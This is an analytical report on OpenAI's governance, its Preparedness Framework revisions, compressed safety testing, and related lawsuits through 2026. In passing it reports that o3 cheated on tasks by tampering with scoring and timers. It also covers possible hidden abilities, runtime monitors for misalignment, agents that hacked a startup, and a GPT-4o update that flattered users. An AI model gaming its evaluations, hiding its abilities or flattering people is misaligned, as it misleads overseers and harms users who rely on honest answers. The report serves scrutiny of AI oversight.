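Supporters of the arrangement like that it combines nonprofit control with access to capital. Taylor called it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Delaware Senator Chris Coons welcomed a deal that left a nonprofit in control but let OpenAI compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). California Attorney General Bonta said his office had won concessions to protect charitable assets and prioritise safety (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on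 OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen considered the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board at least tried to do so when it dismissed Altman in 2023, and Kolter's later testimony provides some of the evidence Weissman found lacking. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic, which have different legal structures, and concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests.

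The supporters are right that the foundation's powers are now in writing and that two states can enforce them. The foundation also has far more money, but it has put that money into grants, and a lack of money never limited the board's attempts to control the company. The critics' best evidence is the overlap between the boards and the apparent lack of oversight staff. Both make the foundation less likely to use its powers when doing so would seriously hurt the company. The two delays don't show whether it would, because Kolter reported no pushback, so by his account the committee did not have to overrule anyone.

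## How OpenAI decides whether a model may be released

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he names, decides whether to release a model. Since December 2023 a group of staff has advised him under written rules called the Preparedness Framework, and the nonprofit's directors can reverse his decision. Before that, OpenAI shared part of the review with Microsoft.

### The joint board with Microsoft, 2022 to 2023

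The Deployment Safety Board had members from OpenAI and Microsoft and was supposed to review certain models before release. It made sense to include Microsoft because it could put OpenAI's models into its own products. OpenAI's staff and outside red-teamers tested a model, the joint board considered the results, and the nonprofit's directors, who ranked above it, could intervene. But those directors relied on Altman and his staff to tell them which models the joint board had approved.

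Two disputed cases came up again at the 2026 trial. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the joint board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied using an OpenAI model, then confirmed that it had done so without the joint board's review. Some users got strange or hostile replies, but there is no known case of serious harm. Microsoft ran the test, so Altman was not solely responsible for the failure, but it showed that one of the two companies on the joint board could bypass its review.

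The other case concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers thought the model did not need the joint board's review, and that what he told her was untrue. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Murati's account supports only the second claim, because a false statement about whether a review was needed doesn't prove that none took place.

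Molo asked David Schizer, his expert on nonprofits, to assume the claim was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He is right that such conduct would harm oversight even if it harmed no users. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 Turbo hurt anyone because of a missing review.

OpenAI has answered in general terms. Axios reports that Altman told the jury he was honest. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety did not cause his dismissal. Neither statement addresses what the lawyers advised about GPT-4 Turbo.

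### The first Preparedness Framework

On 18 December 2023, four weeks after Altman's return, the company published OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). A model was to pass through these steps:

1. A Preparedness team tests the model before, during and after training, and whenever the effective computing behind it more than doubles. The team removes the safeguards and may train the model further for a harmful task, to find the worst it can do.
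2. The team rates each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical, then repeats the tests with safeguards in place. It records both results on a scorecard.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, reviews the evidence. Its chair sends a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership and a copy to the board.
4. The chief executive or his deputy decides.
5. The board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

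OpenAI illustrated the process with an imaginary model that scores "high" on persuasion. The advisory group accepts the score and agrees on safeguards, the chief executive approves them, and the model scores "medium" in new tests. An outside auditor confirms the result before OpenAI releases the model.

Everyone in this example agrees. If the advisory group objected, the chief executive could still launch the model. OpenAI wrote that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" and that leadership could decide without it. Only the board could then stop him, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had just left the board.

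### Weaker outside checks in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, was still the published version in late 2026. It left the final decision with the chief executive but replaced the scorecard with two reports. A Capabilities Report gives the test results. If a model reaches a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report describes how the model could cause severe harm, what OpenAI has done to prevent it, and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.

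OpenAI changed several of the checks on its own leadership at the same time.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the advisory group | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Informing the board | Monthly reports, and documents on decisions without having to ask | The board's safety committee has "visibility" and can demand reports |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
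| Emergency drills | Recommended at least yearly | No longer a priority |
| Informing staff | Reports and decisions visible within OpenAI, with redactions | Staff may request a summary |

Each change gives leadership more discretion or gives other people less information by default. The drills are a particular loss because in 2023 OpenAI wanted to use them to practise its response to an emergency and to test how that response would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". It replaced them with continuous red-teaming, which can find weaknesses in a model or a safeguard but does not test how managers act under pressure to launch.

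OpenAI also moved towards automated tests, explaining that it could now build and release better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. That pace of release depends partly on its need for revenue. Slower work, such as laboratory studies and red-teaming by human experts, became a "deep dive" that the advisory group could request. Automated tests are a sensible first filter, and OpenAI promised to check them periodically against the slower methods.

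### Which risks count

In 2023 OpenAI tracked four types of risk. In 2025 it kept three tracked categories, which can block a release, and moved several other risks into "research categories", which it studies but does not test for in the same way. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its Preparedness Framework written to meet California and European Union law. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

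| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 | Legal companion, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Covered, with threat models still in development |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed | Covered as "harmful manipulation" |
| Autonomy | Tracked | AI self-improvement tracked; self-replication and long independent action in research | Covered as "loss of control" |

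The removal of persuasion from the tracked risks drew the most criticism. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described it as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that a tracked risk must be able to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, investigations of misuse, and support for laws on labelling AI-generated content.

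That is reasonable for ordinary political advertising or scams. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 definition of "critical" persuasion, a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI had called such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The blogger thezvi made this objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and added that OpenAI's o3 model had recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

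The legal companion restores manipulation to OpenAI's list of severe risks and sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. But OpenAI also says in it that its method for assessing manipulation is at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Manipulation is therefore unlikely to delay a launch.

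### What blocks a release

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower on every risk with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could develop a model further only if the score was "high" or lower.

In 2025 OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and stopped scoring models with their safeguards in place. A model with High capability now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model.

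The 2023 rules also let OpenAI release a very capable model if safeguards brought its score down, so the change was not simply a loosening. The old method had a defect, because a model that refuses dangerous requests in a test may still answer them when a determined user rephrases the question. OpenAI now has to consider each way the harm could happen and measure whether the relevant safeguard works.

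Nobody outside OpenAI can check the release decision against a number. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new structure more sensible but said it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not state how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked. The critique is more convincing, because "sufficiently" is a judgment, and the person who makes it is also responsible for the company's revenue.

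OpenAI also lowered the critical threshold for cyberattacks and raised the one for biological and chemical weapons. In 2023, a model reached the critical level for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit unknown flaws across all software. In 2025, it was enough to do this in many well-protected critical systems, so a model would trigger the strictest rules sooner. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI removed one of the 2023 tests for the critical level, whether a model could help anyone at all make a known weapon. The 2025 version reserves that level for models that can help create highly dangerous new threats or carry out the whole process without people.

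For self-improvement, a model reaches the High level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model at this level requires tighter security but no new safeguards before release. The Critical level covers a model that could do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or one that speeds up progress to five times its 2024 rate for several months.

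### When a rival releases a dangerous model first

The 2025 version contains a provision with no counterpart in 2023. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
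- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's defence is that a rival's release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could help. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack and can all get it from a rival's unprotected model. If OpenAI loosens its safeguards so that ten of them can also get help from its model, still only 100 people can get help. Strict safeguards would inconvenience legitimate users for little benefit.

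The argument holds only if the two models are close substitutes. If OpenAI's model is better at the task, or reaches people who would never have found the rival's, looser safeguards add to the danger. The second possibility matters because OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users.

OpenAI included the third condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but the condition provides only weak protection against one. A developer can satisfy it by being slightly more careful than the least careful company in the market. If several developers adopted the same rule, each could lower its standards towards that company's and still truthfully claim to be safer. Only the first condition could stop them, and OpenAI itself assesses whether it has met that condition.

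The advisory group also considers the risk that other developers' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for any launch. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore change a decision without anyone invoking the special provision, and OpenAI did not require itself to acknowledge this publicly.

### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

In the 2025 version of the Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it did not do so in time. On 7 August 2026 it determined that a model called Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that it did. Between the two dates, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI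 To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that much of the document dated from 2023.

The rules called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that some training and testing of Astra went ahead under new security requirements, while a "significant number" of other tasks stayed paused until they met those requirements. OpenAI followed its rule if the new requirements count as the safeguards it had to specify. But in that case, it was writing the requirements in the same weeks it had to apply them, to a model it already had and wanted to release.

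Under the new requirements, automated monitors inspect a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions while it works with software tools. They are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, which suggests that the company took the requirements seriously.

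The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in these rules. The 2025 version required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) when OpenAI put a model with High cyber capability into large-scale internal use. But the break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI admitted in August that it had not been monitoring every test and training run in which models used tools.

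By November OpenAI had described a process with more decision points. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model starts in research, where OpenAI keeps it in sealed computing environments, then moves to practical use by employees and finally to the public. Each move requires a safety review, so OpenAI can now hold a model back before the launch decision. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the committee of the nonprofit's board oversees them.

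OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long relied on them in aviation and nuclear power. Safety cases could fix the vagueness of "sufficiently minimize" by requiring OpenAI to state its reasoning and what would prove it wrong. But in late September, OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify its practices, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

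### The staff who look for problems

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to this amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

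The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing OpenAI had in 2023. If total capacity then quadrupled, the same amount would be only 5% of it. OpenAI fell short of even that commitment, which suggests that it prioritized products and new models when computing was scarce.

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever left. He wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team that month and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

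A few days after Leike's criticism, OpenAI (2024) published a list of ten safety practices. The company noted that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o, then its newest model, and promised to add time for safety testing before major launches.

Rosie Campbell worked on another team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI, especially the risk that a few companies could end up with most of the power it brings. She testified that OpenAI came to focus less on research and more on products while she was there. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI would dissolve her team. Its members could look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none where she could continue the work she wanted to do, so she left. She told the court that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work.

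Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that building commercial AI products takes huge amounts of computing, which OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. But she said this computing was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her view conflicts with the Charter, in which OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. If the Charter is right, her concession helps OpenAI, because OpenAI could not pursue its mission without the money and computing that products bring.

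Neither team could approve or block a model, and the Preparedness staff and the advisory group remained, so the closures did not remove a step from the release process. But they left fewer people whose main job was to think about dangers beyond the next launch, and who might have pressed for stricter rules before a model like Astra made them urgent.

By August 2026, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, was among the senior managers speaking publicly about safety. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she said staff could not continue their work until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

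California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state has yet to prove these claims. That month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR will look at OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.

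The agreements restore some of the independent checking that OpenAI dropped in 2025, but the assessors only investigate and report, and OpenAI still decides whether to release a model. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but argued that their access falls short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That will make it harder to report on pressure to launch, which employees may describe in conversation but which may leave little trace in test results.

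## Reported cuts in safety-testing time

Most of what outsiders know about pressure to launch at OpenAI comes from employees and testers who spoke to newspapers anonymously. They mainly complain that OpenAI allowed up to six months to test GPT-4 but a week or less for parts of the testing of some later models. System cards and outside testers' reports support much of this, though the figures don't all measure the same thing.

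### Testing times, 2023 to 2026

In the summer of 2024, the Washington Post reported on the testing of GPT-4o in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. The Financial Times reported on the testing of o3 in April 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats that report's main claims, including its claim that GPT-4 was given six months of testing.

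miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected most of the other figures from system cards and from reports by METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could cause catastrophes. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list may contain errors. It includes only models for which someone disclosed a testing time, and its last OpenAI entry is GPT-5.5.

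| Model and release | Reported testing time | Who reports it | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Up to six months | An unnamed person, to the Financial Times | |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | One week for tests of catastrophic risks; about ten weeks of outside red-teaming before launch | The Washington Post; OpenAI's system card | Timing was "squeezed", but OpenAI "didn't cut corners" |
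| o1-mini and o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 12 days and 6 days for METR | METR, quoted by miclchen | |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | 7 days for METR, with an earlier version | OpenAI's system card, quoted by miclchen | The card reports "extensive safety evaluations" |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers of o3; 15 days or three weeks for METR | Unnamed people, to the Financial Times; OpenAI; METR | Automated tests save time |
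| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Three weeks for METR; "several weeks" for Microsoft's red team | METR and OpenAI's system card, quoted by miclchen | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks for METR | METR, quoted by miclchen | |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days for SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | OpenAI's system card, quoted by miclchen | |

Safety-testing time fell sharply between GPT-4 and the models of 2024, but it has not declined steadily since. METR had six days with o1-preview and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. SecureBio's eight days are not directly comparable with METR's figures because SecureBio runs different tests.

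Other developers also give outside testers little time. According to miclchen, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted to develop would have taken too long. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most kinds of severe risk. Of the OpenAI models in the table that were released after the code, only GPT-5 comes close. METR received a first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks on the evaluation.

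### GPT-4o and the fixed launch date

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's leaders had already set a May 2024 launch date. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet that date.

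Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the model. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process" and complained that leaders had planned the party before knowing whether the model was safe to release.

A representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team also spoke to the Post anonymously. He said he had realised that the schedule would be tight and had raised it in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

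A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing the tests so it could start them as soon as it had the final model. It arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect limited time to analyse the results. The team then ran the tests in a single week.

The fallback was a precaution, because it let OpenAI withhold a dangerous version of GPT-4o without a dispute over the schedule. It also protected the launch date. OpenAI planned to release some version in May whatever the tests found in the new one, and only a fault that also affected the older version would have forced a delay.

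The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI could have cancelled it and even the employees who objected to the rush expected the model to pass. The warning to the advisory group is more serious, because the group's job was to question the results.

The representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted the timing was "squeezed". "This (was) just not the best way to do it," he said, and afterwards the team had told itself, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, had held back some audio and video features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

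These statements are consistent if cutting corners means skipping tests. The employees complained that leaders chose the date first and made the tests fit it, and the representative's account supports them on that point. OpenAI has confirmed the single week, the tight schedule, the fallback and the rehearsals. The reports of the early party invitation and the internal complaints come from unnamed people, though OpenAI did not deny either in the statements the Post printed.

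William Saunders, a former research engineer, made a similar complaint under his own name. He described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done "in service of meeting the shipping date". He had resigned in February 2024, so he was describing work before the GPT-4o tests.

### A system card twelve weeks late

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch. METR published its GPT-4o report the same week, according to the list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Until then, people outside OpenAI had no full account of the tests by which to judge the release.

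The test results support the decision to launch GPT-4o. OpenAI rated the model low on three of the four risks it tracked and borderline medium on persuasion, and its rules allowed it to release a model with those ratings. But OpenAI ran and rated these tests itself.

The card also shows that the single week was only part of the testing. More than 100 outside red-teamers worked in four phases from early March to late June:

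- 10 people tried early versions still in development.
- 30 tested versions with the first safeguards.
- 65 tested later versions, including candidates for release.
- 65 tested final candidates through the iPhone app.

About ten weeks of the testing came before the launch and six weeks after it. In the last phase, testers used the new voice mode. OpenAI had postponed that feature for more safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Some of the testing after launch was therefore of a feature the public could not yet use.

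### o3 and the outside testers

The Financial Times published *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) on 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3. Citing eight sources, it reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its newest models. One person involved in testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." They blamed demand for the hurry, which they called "reckless".

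Another person said that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If so, a week of the same testing would not have revealed them.

Other complaints were about what OpenAI tested. OpenAI had committed to test versions of its models fine-tuned (trained further) for harmful tasks, but the Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini, an earlier, smaller model, gives a fine-tuning result only for GPT-4o.

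A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, versions saved partway through development, and then releasing a model with further changes.

OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard existed for tests such as fine-tuning.

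METR had longer to test o3 than the "just days" described by the Financial Times' sources. OpenAI's o3 system card says METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR's own report, as miclchen quotes it, says the work took "only three weeks". The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days.

Both accounts could be true. METR evaluated earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI says it gave outside testers both early checkpoints and release candidates. A group could have had weeks with an early version of o3 and only days with the version OpenAI was about to launch. No public document gives the schedule for every tester, so the claim that some had less than a week still rests on unnamed sources.

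In the time it had, METR found that o3 tried to get a high score by cheating in about 1% of all attempts. In one task, making a program run faster on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, sometimes by changing the timer so that the program appeared faster than it was.

According to OpenAI's summary, METR warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances when they test a model after training has finished. If o3 had deliberately hidden some of its abilities, METR might not have been able to tell from its output. OpenAI had also shared only some of its internal test results. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk.

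More days would not have solved most of these problems. METR thought testers would probably need to test models during development and analyse their internal reasoning. Time may have mattered more with o1-preview, for which METR had six days. In a summary of that work, METR said it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

METR takes no payment for these evaluations, but companies including OpenAI give it free access to their models. Because METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for the next evaluation, its remark about "only three weeks" is more telling than the same complaint from an outside critic.

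### What a testing time measures

Time for outside red-teaming before launch fell by more than half in fourteen months, from about six months for GPT-4 to about ten weeks for GPT-4o, while the models became more capable. OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release, but did not state how long each had access. The popular comparison between six months for GPT-4 and one week for GPT-4o exaggerates the fall, because the six months appear to cover most of GPT-4's testing, while the week covers only GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks.

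Which version testers receive matters as much as how long they have to test it. Months of testing an early checkpoint can reveal dangerous knowledge that will still be in the final model, but can't confirm that the final safeguards work. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested another OpenAI model, o1, before its release and cautioned that an updated version might give different results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI claims that its checkpoints are nearly identical to the released models. This is plausible for late checkpoints, but outsiders would need to test both versions to check it.

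Calendar days are also a poor measure of effort. Because the Preparedness team had rehearsed, it could spend more of its single week testing. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but a human expert needs time to learn how the model behaves and try new lines of attack.

A toy model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a model has one serious fault, which testers working at a normal rate would take 60 days to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each day. If they work for *t* days at *k* times the normal rate, the chance that they find it is

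1 − e^(−*kt*/60).

| Testing time | Rate of work | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Normal | 11% |
| Three weeks | Normal | 30% |
| 180 days | Normal | 95% |
| One week | Ten times normal | 69% |

These numbers are illustrative. They support OpenAI's argument that automation can make up for lost time, since ten times the effort raises the chance of finding the fault in one week from 11% to 69%. But testers would still miss the fault in almost a third of cases, and would need about 26 times the normal effort to match 180 days of normal testing.

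The model also overestimates how much short tests can find, because it treats effort and time as interchangeable. Automation can repeat known tests quickly, but it can't do much to speed up a study of how people change over weeks of talking to a chatbot. The model also applies only if somebody is testing for the fault. Otherwise, the chance of finding it stays close to zero however long the testing lasts, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

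### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company's frank account of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is the main source for what happened internally.

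OpenAI tunes a model partly by training it to produce answers that score higher on several reward signals. For this update, it combined several changes meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

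Suppose an accurate but unwelcome answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total and user feedback for 30%, the accurate answer scores higher overall, at 0.74 to 0.62. If the weights change to 40% and 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.68. Training would then push the model towards flattery, though nobody had decided that it should.

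OpenAI's automated tests of the new version, including those of its behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, though the company had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm caused by malicious users.

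Several of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, said this one "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose its metrics over these impressions and released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

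The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI measures such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. Training the model to get approval would therefore also improve its results on the test.

OpenAI did not say how long it had tested the update and did not blame a deadline, so the episode is poor evidence that OpenAI cuts testing short. It better illustrates how a company can let signs of popularity outweigh its own experts' judgment, a risk that grows when staff also have growth targets to meet.

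OpenAI noticed the model's flattery within two days of completing the release, which supports its view that wide use exposes faults its testers miss. By then it had released the update in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release. It also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that it had included too little information in its release notes. OpenAI describes its safety tests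 in system cards for major launches, so an update like this could change how ChatGPT treated people without a comparable public record of testing.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

Families began suing OpenAI over deaths that they blame partly on ChatGPT, and several of the lawsuits concern GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, saying its priority was to make sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

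In November 2025, two legal groups filed complaints centred on the claim of rushed testing. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the complaints allege that Altman learned Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and ordered GPT-4o's launch for the day before, reducing months of planned safety testing to one week.

The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose, similarly alleged in May 2026 that OpenAI skipped necessary tests to keep up with Google (CNA, *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice*).

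These allegations go further than the Post's account of the GPT-4o launch. The newspaper's sources described a fixed launch date and tests compressed into a week, but they did not say that OpenAI had abandoned months of planned testing, chosen the date to beat Google, or left out tests. The families' lawyers may find proof of the additional claims in OpenAI's internal documents. But the complaints also rely on the Preparedness team's admission that the timing was "squeezed", so they do not independently confirm the Post's account.

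State governments have made broader claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety and of moving from one release to the next "with insufficient safety testing". Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* adds that they accuse it of misleading users about how well it had tested ChatGPT. The eight states coordinated and used the same outside lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the eight suits provide little more evidence than one would.

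OpenAI points to its current safeguards. It told reporters that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, and that the chatbot is no substitute for medical care. It gave a similar answer in October 2026, when Bowen Wan's parents sued over GPT-4o's alleged advice that she stop taking her epilepsy medication (Black Enterprise, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*, 2026). OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, one day after Wan died.

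*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply to the states that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls, and that no system could be perfect. In that statement, OpenAI did not address the claim of insufficient testing. Held's 2024 denial remains the company's most direct answer on GPT-4o.

Even if the families prove that OpenAI rushed the tests in May 2024, they may struggle to connect this to the deaths. The tests compressed into a week covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Another month of those tests would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o behaves in long conversations with a suicidal teenager. The outside red-teamers did look at the risk that users would treat the model as human, and more time might have helped them examine it. In 2025, OpenAI admitted that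 it had no release test for sycophancy, which bears more directly on the families' allegations.

The length of testing also matters more in a negligence claim, which concerns how carefully a company acted, than in a strict product liability claim. A careful maker can still lose a strict liability claim if its product was defective.

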